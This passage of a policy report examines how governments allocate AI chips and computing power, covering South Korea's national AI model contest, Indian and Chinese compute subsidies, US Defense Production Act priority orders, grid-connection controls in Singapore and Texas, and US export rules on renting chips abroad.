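On 13 August, Motif's model ranked first among the four teams' models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark that made up 25 of the 100 points. The ministry called it the best model from any country except the United States and China, but eliminated Motif five days later.

| Team | Score on the index | Points in the contest |
|---|---|---|
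| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 65.8 |

The index scores come from Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). The ministry at first kept the contest points secret to protect the companies. It published them on 27 August after Motif demanded them and the other teams agreed, according to Kim (2026) in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*. 유 (2026) reports in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* that Motif accepted its elimination but filed an objection nine days later, though it ruled out rejoining the contest.

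Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) says user ratings decided Motif's elimination. But in an interview session published in 안's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (2026), Ryu denied that any one category was decisive.

The published numbers mostly support Money Today's account. LG came last on benchmarks, four points behind the leader. If Motif was the leader, as its lead on the index suggests, it must have scored about seven points less than LG across the other two categories to finish 3.2 behind overall. The experts' marks differed by at most 2.4 points, so the users' ratings must have put Motif nearly five points behind LG, and without them Motif would have beaten LG.

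The result could still be right, because a ministry that wants companies and public offices to use Korean models has good reason to ask users what they think. Some people in the industry also suspected a team of tuning its model to the index, although Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warned that if a foreign ranking has too much weight, the national budget will be optimised for that ranking, according to *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026). He also wanted usability measured with reproducible numbers, such as response times and running costs, instead of impressions. His second criticism seems the better one, because the user panel consisted of 49 professionals and 185 members of the public scoring models from 1 to 5, which is a weak basis for moving 768 chips.

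On paper, Motif's chips went to the three remaining teams. Four teams with 768 B200s each would have had 3,072, and the three now get about 1,000 each. Dividing Motif's 768 equally among them would bring each to 1,024. The ministry may have changed the leases instead of reassigning the same machines, but the total hardly grew. Ryu ruled out special support for Motif, which can apply to other state programmes like any other company. Money Today (2026) reports that, under one of these programmes, the government chose Naver Cloud as one of the contractors for a national AI data centre costing 2 trillion won.

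The ministry uses a gentler rule in a related programme for medical and scientific models. Each team keeps its 256 B200s if it scores at least 70 points, and both teams passed the interim evaluation, according to Digital Today. A fixed standard takes chips from weak teams without forcing out a good one, but it frees no chips when every team passes.

### From sharing chips to concentrating them

A more basic problem with the contest is that even the best Korean model is far behind. Motif scored 47 on the index, compared with 63 for the leading model. When the ministry asked the competing companies what it would take to reach the frontier, they told it to pool resources, Ryu said in The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026).

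The government now plans a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won, including 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. The government would receive shares in return for its investment, which companies would have to match. At the current rate, 3.9 trillion won would pay for the contest's chips for about 16 years.

The contest is still under way. The ministry will choose the final two teams in February 2027 and offer them priority in the frontier programme, according to *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026). It is less clear what else they will receive, because the ministry had planned to support them through 2027 but put that support under review in August. Ryu pointed out that the application guidelines had always allowed the government to adjust or suspend support, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two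 tracks*. Companies therefore have to plan training runs without knowing whether they will keep their chips if they win.

### Paying part of the bill in India and China

The IndiaAI Mission leaves the chips with private cloud companies and subsidises their customers. Providers bid in a government tender and have to match the lowest price for each type of chip. Approved startups, researchers and public bodies then rent at that price, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill. By late 2025 the programme offered about 38,000 chips at an average of 65 rupees (about 75 US cents) an hour. Besides the subsidy, the average is low because the tender pushed prices down and because it includes chips weaker than the H100.

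India still selects some users by merit. In 2025 it granted 4,096 H100s to Sarvam AI, a startup building an Indian language model. That was several times as many as a Korean team had at the time.

Chinese cities issue computing vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for renting computing capacity. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that at least 17 cities had promised them, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. Shenzhen later announced up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers. They pay up to half of a contract for training a model, or up to 60% for a startup, with a limit of 10 million yuan per applicant. If a chip-hour costs 20 yuan, Shenzhen's full budget would cover half the cost of 50 million chip-hours, or about 5,700 chips running all year.

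Subsidies like these can be quick to award, because officials check an invoice or a contract and don't have to rank research proposals. They suit companies that can pay half the bill, but a professor with no budget gets more from a free grant of 5,000 hours than from a 50% discount.

### Idle chips and new chips

A shared supercomputer wastes fairly little capacity when one user pauses, because the scheduler can start the next job in the queue. South Korea reserves chips for particular teams, so they can sit idle while a team prepares data or studies its last result. The state is also buying a larger stock of about 13,000 chips, and it plans to reassign idle ones as demand changes, according to the OECD. When a government subsidizes rented hours, it pays only for time that somebody uses, and the cloud company bears most of the cost of idle machines.

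Whether a programme adds capacity depends on what the money buys. Isambard-AI gave Britain chips that it would not otherwise have had. The NAIRR mostly redirects time on existing machines. If data centres have idle machines, a voucher puts them to use by bringing in customers who would otherwise have stayed away. If the machines are full, the voucher mainly lets one customer outbid another, and some of the subsidy goes to higher rental prices.

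When chip production is at its limit, even a new public cluster adds little to the world's computing capacity, because its chips would otherwise have gone to another buyer, perhaps in another country. A government may intend this diversion if it wants domestic researchers to have chips.

### Measured against one commercial cluster

Governments often say that these programmes widen access to AI. The table shows how long the 100,000 H100s that xAI's Memphis data centre opened with in 2024 would take to supply as many chip-hours as various public grants. Companies have since built much larger data centres.

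| Grant | Chip-hours | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| EU Playground | 5,000 | 3 minutes |
| UK Rapid Access, maximum | 20,000 | 12 minutes |
| Voltage Park's donation to the NAIRR | 1 million | 10 hours |
| UK open call, largest project | 1.4 million | 14 hours |
| EU Large Scale, maximum | 2.4 million | 24 hours |
| One Korean team, six months | 4.4 million | 44 hours |
| UK open call, all projects | 8 million | 80 hours |

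The Korean figure would be about 100 hours after adjusting for the B200's higher speed. India's programme is unusually large, with more than a third as many chips as the Memphis cluster had when it opened, though many users share them.

Small grants can still help researchers a great deal. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes doctoral students in Utah who test whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain accurate and trustworthy. It also mentions a grant of 5,000 hours to David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Such projects need good chips for a limited time, but far fewer than 100,000.

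The largest grants are big enough to train a serious model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, released in December 2024, which is only slightly more than the EU's maximum. That figure excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, and frontier models have become more expensive to train since. Public programmes widen access to AI research, but they give almost nobody access to the scale at which the leading companies now train. South Korea's plan to devote 10,000 chips to a single project suggests that its government has reached the same conclusion.

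## Compulsory orders and control through electricity supply

A government can order a chip supplier to fill its orders before those of other customers. It can also decide which data centres may draw power from the grid, which determines whether the chips in them can run. The main American law for compulsory orders is the Defense Production Act of 1950.

### What a rated order does to the queue

Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to perform certain contracts before others when he considers this necessary or appropriate for national defence. BIS, the export-licensing agency, also runs this priority system for most industrial products. A contract becomes a rated order when a government department marks it with a priority rating and a delivery date. The supplier generally has to accept the order, but it can insist on its usual terms and price.

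Rated orders are either DO or DX. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules, DO orders go before unrated orders, and DX orders go before both. The Defense Department rates most of its contracts DO and keeps DX for a few highest-priority programmes.

A supplier that receives a rated order has to rearrange its schedule only as much as needed to meet the delivery date, so the order doesn't automatically go to the front of the queue.

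Suppose a supplier makes 40,000 chips a month and has sold all its output through April. In late January, after the supplier has shipped that month's chips, the Defense Department places a DO order for 20,000 chips for delivery in February. Three companies, X, Y and Z, hold the unrated orders.

| Month | Original schedule | If everyone moves back | If only X waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | X 40,000 | Government 20,000, X 20,000 | Government 20,000, X 20,000 |
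| March | Y 40,000 | X 20,000, Y 20,000 | Y 40,000 |
| April | Z 40,000 | Y 20,000, Z 20,000 | Z 40,000 |
| May | Unsold | Z 20,000 | X 20,000 |

The supplier can choose either schedule, because the rules don't rank unrated customers against each other. The total delay is 60,000 chip-months either way. If everyone moves back, three batches of 20,000 chips each arrive one month late. If only X waits, its 20,000 chips arrive three months late. The total would be 220,000 chip-months if the supplier had sold out until the end of December. I expect a supplier to protect its biggest customers, so most of the delay could fall on a small cloud company or a university.

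If X's order also had a DO rating, the supplier would have to reject the government's February date and offer March, when it could take the chips from Y. If the government's order were rated DX, it would displace X's order in February.

The supplier also has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers, but the Act can't compel a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. An American chip designer would have to give the government chips that TSMC was already making for another customer, so the order would change who receives the chips but do little to increase the supply.

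### Allocating the whole supply

Title I also allows the government to divide up a scarce supply among many users. BIS set out its procedures in *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). The current regulation, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, provides for three types of allocation order:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that it expects to receive. BIS could tell a chip designer to keep back 10% of next quarter's production.
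- A directive makes a company do something or stop doing it. BIS could order a data centre to move its chips from one purpose to another.
- An allotment fixes the maximum quantity that may go to a specified use. BIS could limit the number of new chips for commercial AI training.

The government has rarely used these powers since the Cold War. One exception came in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted exports of masks and gloves to keep them for American hospitals.

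Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The statute requires these findings only for controlling general distribution, so an ordinary order for 20,000 chips wouldn't need them. In *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes them more broadly, as a condition for any use of Title I.

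AI chips would probably pass the first test. The second is harder to meet, because the Defense Department could get 20,000 chips with a rated order without disrupting most of the market. The government would have a stronger case if it needed a large share of all new chips. A court would also probably be reluctant to second-guess the president on national defence.

### Compensation and liability

The government pays for what it orders, but the customers who have to wait normally get nothing. Section 707 of the Act protects a supplier from damages when it breaks a contract to comply with a government order. Those customers would also struggle to recover their losses from the government. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire production, and a firm called Omnia lost a profitable contract to buy some of the steel. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed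 Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract.

A company that wilfully refuses a rated order risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible risks up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a chip company, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

### Is the Act in force?

The Act is still in force in early December 2026, but it is due to expire on 11 December. A stopgap spending law moved the expiry date back from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

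Congress could extend the Act in another stopgap or in the annual defence bill. As of 30 November, members had not agreed on a plan for a stopgap, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported. In December 2025, Congress used that year's defence bill to extend the Act to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) lists this year's defence bill among the business still pending on 3 December.

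A short lapse in the Act would cause limited disruption. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies can't sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones during a lapse. They can arguably still place orders under umbrella contracts that already have a rating. Section 707 doesn't expire, so suppliers keep their legal protection.

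A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 but let the president use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. This condition might not restrain a president much, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority and often do.

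### Does cloud time count?

Title I covers materials, services and facilities. A chip is clearly a material and a data centre is a facility. An hour of rented computing is probably a service, because the Act defines services to include work needed for national defence programmes. Its definition of a facility also covers services connected with the use of a building.

BIS can't apply its priority rules to certain communications services covered by a separate executive order, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. A cloud company could argue that this exclusion applies to it because it sells communications. The exclusion might protect the network connection between a customer and a data centre, but running calculations on a chip is a different service. The government seems to have the better argument, though I don't know of a court decision on the point.

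The classification matters because the two findings the government must make before controlling the civilian market refer to a "material". If cloud time is purely a service, the government might be able to allocate it without making those findings. Cloud companies would presumably argue that rationing the use of chips amounts to rationing chips.

An order for cloud time could also provide computing capacity much faster than an order for hardware, because the chips are already installed and powered. But the provider might have to interrupt a customer's training run, whereas an order for chips only delays another buyer's future capacity.

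### The Controlled Materials Plan

The United States learned during the Second World War that priority ratings stop working if the government issues too many of them. A rating put a buyer ahead of others, but nobody had checked that there was enough metal for every buyer with one. By 1942 the armed services had given so many contracts high ratings that a factory could have a highly rated contract and still not get any steel.

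The War Production Board, which ran the industrial war effort, announced the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942. It began operating in the second quarter of 1943 and ended with the war in 1945. It allotted three metals (steel, copper and aluminium) every quarter:

1. Manufacturers listed how much of each metal their products needed and when.
2. Claimant agencies, such as the Army, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the office for civilian supply, added up the needs of the programmes they were responsible for.
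3. The Board compared the total claims with what the mills could produce, and cut the claims to fit.
4. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, which passed shares on to their subcontractors.
5. A manufacturer put its allotment number on its order, and the mill supplied the metal.

For standard products that many programmes used, such as small motors, the Board's own industry divisions gave metal directly to the manufacturers.

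The most important change was that allotments had to add up to the available supply. An agency that wanted more steel for ships had to take it from something else or persuade the Board to cut another agency. The agencies knew their own programmes, so the Board didn't have to judge thousands of individual products. Nearly every weapon needed at least one of the three metals, so controlling them gave the Board influence over almost all military production. The plan still involved a lot of paperwork, and the Board needed separate controls for components such as valves and bearings, because a shortage of these could hold up a ship that had all its steel.

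Chips are similar in that a few companies produce them, almost every large AI project needs them, and officials can count them. The Defense Department, the Energy Department, public research bodies and commercial developers could each have a claimant agency.

But a shipyard could work out how much steel a ship needed, while an AI developer can nearly always use more computing power. Its request would reflect its ambitions, and the agencies would have little basis for cutting it. Chips also last for years and their owners can rent them out, so controlling new deliveries would not control the use of chips already delivered. And the steel mills were mostly in the United States, while most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

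A closer equivalent to wartime steel might be the inputs for chips, especially advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory. Allocating these would address the shortage where it arises. It would require the cooperation of Taiwan and South Korea, and would probably have to be done through an international agreement rather than an American order.

### Priority orders in the European Union

The EU Chips Act of 2023 also provides for priority orders, but they are much harder to use. The Council, which represents the member states, must first declare a chip supply crisis on a proposal from the European Commission. The Commission can then require certain companies to put crisis-related products for critical sectors ahead of their other orders, at a fair price. The companies are protected if they break other contracts as a result.

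The EU's power to issue priority orders mainly reaches chip factories with special status under the Act and companies that accepted, in return for public support, that they might receive such orders. The American law covers suppliers whether or not they have taken public money. The EU's approach is fairer to companies, but few of the relevant factories make anything close to advanced AI chips, so a priority order to a European carmaker's supplier wouldn't help an AI developer waiting for Nvidia chips.

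In October 2025 a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, interrupted supplies to European carmakers, but the Council didn't declare a crisis. The Commission was already consulting on a revision of the Chips Act, usually called Chips Act 2.0. For AI chips, making priority orders easier to issue wouldn't be enough, because Europe would still lack factories that could fill them.

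### Orders to AI companies

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers of very powerful AI models and owners of large computing clusters to report information to the US government. The order did not require anyone to hand over models or chips. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to remove some restrictions on military use of its Claude models. The department instead penalized the company by labelling it a supply-chain risk. The dispute concerned the terms on which Anthropic would supply a model. An order giving the government priority for Nvidia's chips would have a much stronger legal basis, because rated orders normally require a company to deliver a standard product earlier.

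During the 2021 chip shortage, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked chipmakers and their customers for information about their inventories and orders, and suggested that she might use the Act if they refused.

Trump used the Act for other purposes in 2026, helping munitions makers coordinate (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*) and funding fuel refining (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026). Some government computers have probably contained AI chips bought with a DO rating, since the rating is so common. I know of no public case in which the government used a DO rating to take AI chips from a commercial customer.

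*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes a far more drastic use of the Act. In one of its endings, the president uses the Act to shut down the leading company's American competitors and sell most of their compute to that company, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The scenario is speculative and is not evidence that a government plans to do this or that the law would allow it.

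The forced sale looks legally doubtful. The original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. A directive to divert a facility's use would be more plausible. The competitors would keep their data centres but have to run somebody else's work, and they would almost certainly sue.

### Singapore's competition for megawatts

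Electricity gives governments another way to allocate computing capacity. In the United States, the Energy Department has authority over priority orders for energy, so BIS can't simply add electricity to an order for chips. But governments can control electricity without emergency powers, because a large data centre usually needs permission to build and to connect to the grid.

Singapore has little land and limited access to renewable energy. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, then reopened applications in 2022 with a competition in which officials compared companies' proposals on energy efficiency, international connections and benefits to the economy. In July 2023 they awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants: Equinix, Microsoft, GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. A second competition, launched in December 2025, offered at least 200 megawatts and had stricter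 energy requirements.

The first 80 megawatts could power servers with at most about 64,000 H200 chips, at about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. The number could be lower because the winners could also use the space for ordinary computing.

A competition lets a government choose the projects it values most and ask for something in return. But the electricity it awards doesn't come with chips. ByteDance, as a Chinese company, would still need an American licence to put H200s in Singapore, so a company can win electricity and still be unable to get the chips. Many H200 buyers have had the opposite problem in Hong Kong, where they have nowhere to run their chips.

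Refusing permission can also move a data centre elsewhere without preventing it. While Singapore was not approving new data centres, developers built heavily in neighbouring Johor, Malaysia. Singapore controlled its own electricity use but had much less effect on how much computing capacity the region built.

### The pause in Texas

Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. This delays projects that still need permission to connect, but does not affect the power supply of data centres already running. It also gives developers a reason to build their own power plants and stay off the grid, though turbines have long waiting lists too.

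By late 2025, large electricity users had asked ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, for more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the highest demand the grid had ever met. Many of these requests were speculative, and some developers had submitted requests at several sites for the same project.

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, tries to discourage this. It applies to new users of 75 megawatts or more, which is enough for about 60,000 H200s, not counting the power used for cooling. These users must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. The fee is tiny compared with the cost of such a data centre, so the disclosure rule probably does more to remove duplicates. The law also provides for cutting off large new users during a grid emergency, which gives the state some control over machines after they start running, though only to protect the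 grid.

A pause favours whoever got approval first, including companies that may build slowly or never, whereas Singapore's competition selects the best projects. It also raises the value of existing connections, and their owners can charge more for space in their buildings.

### Chips without power

The number of chips a site can run is limited by how many it has and how many its available power can supply. Suppose the Defense Department receives the 20,000 chips it ordered and they are H200s. Together they need 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the department has only 10 megawatts ready, it can run 8,000 of them and can't use the other 12,000 until it gets more power.

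If company X had a finished data centre waiting for those chips, the order would reduce the country's working compute by 12,000 chips for as long as they sat idle. Idle chips are a real risk. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his main problem was a shortage of powered buildings to plug chips into, and that he could end up with chips in storage.

A government that needs computing capacity quickly should therefore check where the chips will run before taking them from someone else. If it has nowhere to run them, a rated order for cloud time would probably serve it better than an order for chips. A government that wants to slow a developer down can keep new chips idle by refusing a grid connection, but the developer may still be able to rent machines in a data centre that already has power.

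## How an allocation is tightened or withdrawn

The United States can stop a shipment of AI chips in a day, but it has much less power over chips that have already arrived, because they keep working even if the government objects to their owner. Most attempts to withdraw an allocation therefore stop future deliveries and don't affect installed chips. The main exception is the US rule on renting chips that took effect on 19 November 2026.

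### Letters, revocations, rules, listings and statutes

The fastest method is a letter from BIS telling a company that it now needs a licence for a certain product, customer or country. The requirement can apply as soon as the letter arrives. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. BIS doesn't have to publish it, so the public may learn of one only when a listed company warns its shareholders. In August 2022 a letter stopped Nvidia's sales of its best chips to China, six weeks before BIS issued a general rule. Letters can also make a rule apply early. In October 2023 BIS announced restrictions that would take effect after 30 days, but within a week the government told Nvidia that they applied to its chips immediately.

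The export regulations also let BIS suspend or revoke a licence without notice. In May 2024 it revoked some of Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to supply Huawei. Revocation is about as fast as a letter, but it affects only the unused part of a licence. An exporter that had shipped 60,000 of 75,000 approved chips would lose permission to ship the other 15,000.

A rule applies to everyone at once. BIS often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency collects comments. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, one set of rules took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before its formal publication. Companies had until the end of that month to comply with some parts.

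The US Bureau of Industry and Security can take a long time to write a rule, and it sometimes gives companies a long time to comply. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, noted that exporters didn't have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 until 15 May. That delay gave the Trump administration time to drop the rule before it had any effect. The administration then took 18 months to publish a replacement.

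The Entity List names companies that need a licence to receive American technology. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote. A listing takes effect as quickly as any other rule, but the departments first have to assemble a case against each company. BIS added 140 entities in a single day in December 2024, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. A listing can also cut a chip designer off from its manufacturer. After BIS listed two Chinese designers and their subsidiaries in October 2023, foundries needed a licence to send them the chips they had designed, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

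Passing a statute is by far the slowest way to tighten or withdraw an allocation. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over the rental of chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, but neither has become law.

| Method | Who decides | When it takes effect | Goods in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | BIS | On receipt, unless the letter gives a later date | Must stop unless the letter allows them |
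| Suspension or revocation | BIS | On notice | Must stop unless the notice allows them |
| Interim final rule | BIS, usually after consulting other departments | Usually on publication | Often allowed for about 30 days |
| Entity listing | A committee of several departments | Usually on publication | Often allowed for about 30 days |
| Statute | Congress and the president | On the date in the law, often after years of debate | Whatever Congress provides |

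The 30-day allowance covers goods already on their way, which include few AI chips on any given day because the chips mostly travel by air. Chips that are packed and paid for but still in a warehouse normally don't qualify.

A signed contract does not guarantee delivery either. American commercial law generally excuses a seller that misses a delivery because it obeyed a government order in good faith, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Other countries' laws differ. The contract may say who bears the loss, and the buyer may get its deposit back.

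### Why installed chips are harder to reach

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and expects 20,000 more each month. If BIS sends its supplier a letter that stops deliveries from March onward, the company will end the year with 200,000 fewer chips than it had planned. But it will still have the original 100,000, and they will work as well as before.

BIS has three ways to try to affect chips that a buyer already owns. It can restrict support, such as repairs, spare parts and software, which would degrade a data centre over several years. It can require a licence for resale, which keeps the chips from moving to a worse owner but leaves them with the present one. Or it can restrict use by forbidding the owner to rent the chips to certain customers.

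All three depend largely on the owner's cooperation, and the best way to get it is to threaten to withhold future deliveries. A cloud company that plans to buy 50,000 chips next year has a strong reason to follow BIS's orders on the chips it already has. That reason is much weaker if the company has no plans to expand or expects to lose access to American chips anyway.

### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China. Its TPP was about 2,400, half the level at which a data-centre chip needed a licence, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Five days later the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

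Nvidia warned investors that it might lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. The charge came to $4.5 billion because Nvidia reused some materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. The charge was large because few customers elsewhere wanted a chip that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market.

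Chinese companies had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. They kept the chips that had arrived and lost the rest of their orders.

The administration reversed itself in July. Nvidia announced on the 14th that the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and officials linked the decision to a trade deal in which China eased its restrictions on rare-earth exports. The government issued the first licences in August, alongside the agreement to give it 15% of the revenue.

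By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including "backdoors" that could let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. In August officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop working on it. Nvidia eventually sold roughly $60 million of H20s under the new licences, less than 1% of what it had once expected to sell in a single quarter.

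The April letter took effect immediately, but sales did not recover when the United States promised licences three months later. China might have turned against the H20 anyway, since it was already promoting Huawei's chips. It also reportedly took offence when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chips. But the letter must have made it easier for Beijing to argue against buying the H20, because it had shown Chinese buyers that American supply could be cut off without warning.

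### The rental rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could apparently still rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to a sceptical commentary in National Law Review (2026). *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the blog and newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that rented foreign capacity supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute.

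On 16 November BIS released an interim final rule to stop most of this. BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

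The rule's main part is a worldwide end-use control. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. As with direct exports, a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as Chinese.

It takes only 758 H100s or H200s, each with a TPP of 15,832, to exceed the threshold. At about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, 758 H200s draw less than a megawatt, whereas BIS had told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. By National Law Review's calculation, 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s are enough, as are four racks of the GB300 system.

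Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, even if the link is only digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a single whole.

BIS expects a company selling chips to a data centre to obtain records showing whether Chinese companies own or control any of the data centre's clients. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that indirect service counts towards the limit. A Singaporean company that rents chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese client can push the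 data centre over that limit.

The control can also apply long after delivery. If a data centre starts providing Chinese customers with capacity above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, which needs its authorisation even though the chips have not moved. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this in advance, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

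BIS's remote-access rule exempts capacity used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. This could matter a great deal to a company like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. A system that includes a generative model doesn't qualify, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A company that runs a chatbot and a video feed on the same machines would therefore probably lose the exemption.

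The other gap is that the rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Leaving the gap open would be odd, although the United States can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia.

### One more customer

In a hypothetical example, a Japanese data centre has 4,000 H200s and rents 700 of them to two Chinese companies. It then signs a contract to rent 64 more to a game studio in Singapore whose parent company is in Shanghai.

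| Customer | H200s | TPP, in millions | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company in Beijing | 400 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Carmaker in Shenzhen | 300 | 4.75 | 11.08 |
| Game studio in Singapore, owned from Shanghai | 64 | 1.01 | 12.10 |

The studio is the smallest customer, but adding it takes the data centre over 12 million TPP, so the operator now needs authorisation from BIS before it gives the studio access. The effect on new deliveries may be more serious, because the rule applies to all chips destined for a data centre above the threshold. A supplier would also need a licence for chips that the operator wants to rent to a German bank.

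At $3 per chip-hour, the studio would pay at most about $1.7 million a year. Few operators would risk their whole supply of new chips for that. This operator could turn the studio away, apply for a licence, or move one of its Chinese customers to a site with no link to the others. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating Chinese customers' capacity from everyone else's.

It is less clear how to count chips that several customers share. If the studio uses the carmaker's 64 spare chips at night, the operator might count them once or twice. Morrison Foerster says companies should comment on how BIS adds up capacity, among other points. They can do so until 19 January 2027.

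### The 90-day deadline

Operators of data centres that were already providing this much capacity to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

The operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. That could be very difficult, because BIS's usual 90-day limit for reviewing an application doesn't count all of the time a review takes, so even an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline. According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects only about a hundred additional applications a year under the new rule, but many of the first ones are likely to arrive in the same few weeks. BIS has promised to judge each case individually but hasn't listed the factors it will consider.

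Under the rule, an operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator awaiting a large order of new chips, but another operator might choose to keep its Chinese tenants and give up on American chips.

In early December, law firms were still describing the rule in its original form, including Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (3 December 2026). Goods already in transit on 19 November could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

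### Five countries and the foundries

Some Chinese companies had chips smuggled through third countries, so the rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. It will consider how well each country enforces export controls and how closely the country works with BIS, according to National Law Review (2026).

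Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on who received which chips. Microsoft could therefore keep supplying its own data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for approval. But the exemption doesn't cover the worldwide control on renting, so Microsoft would still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

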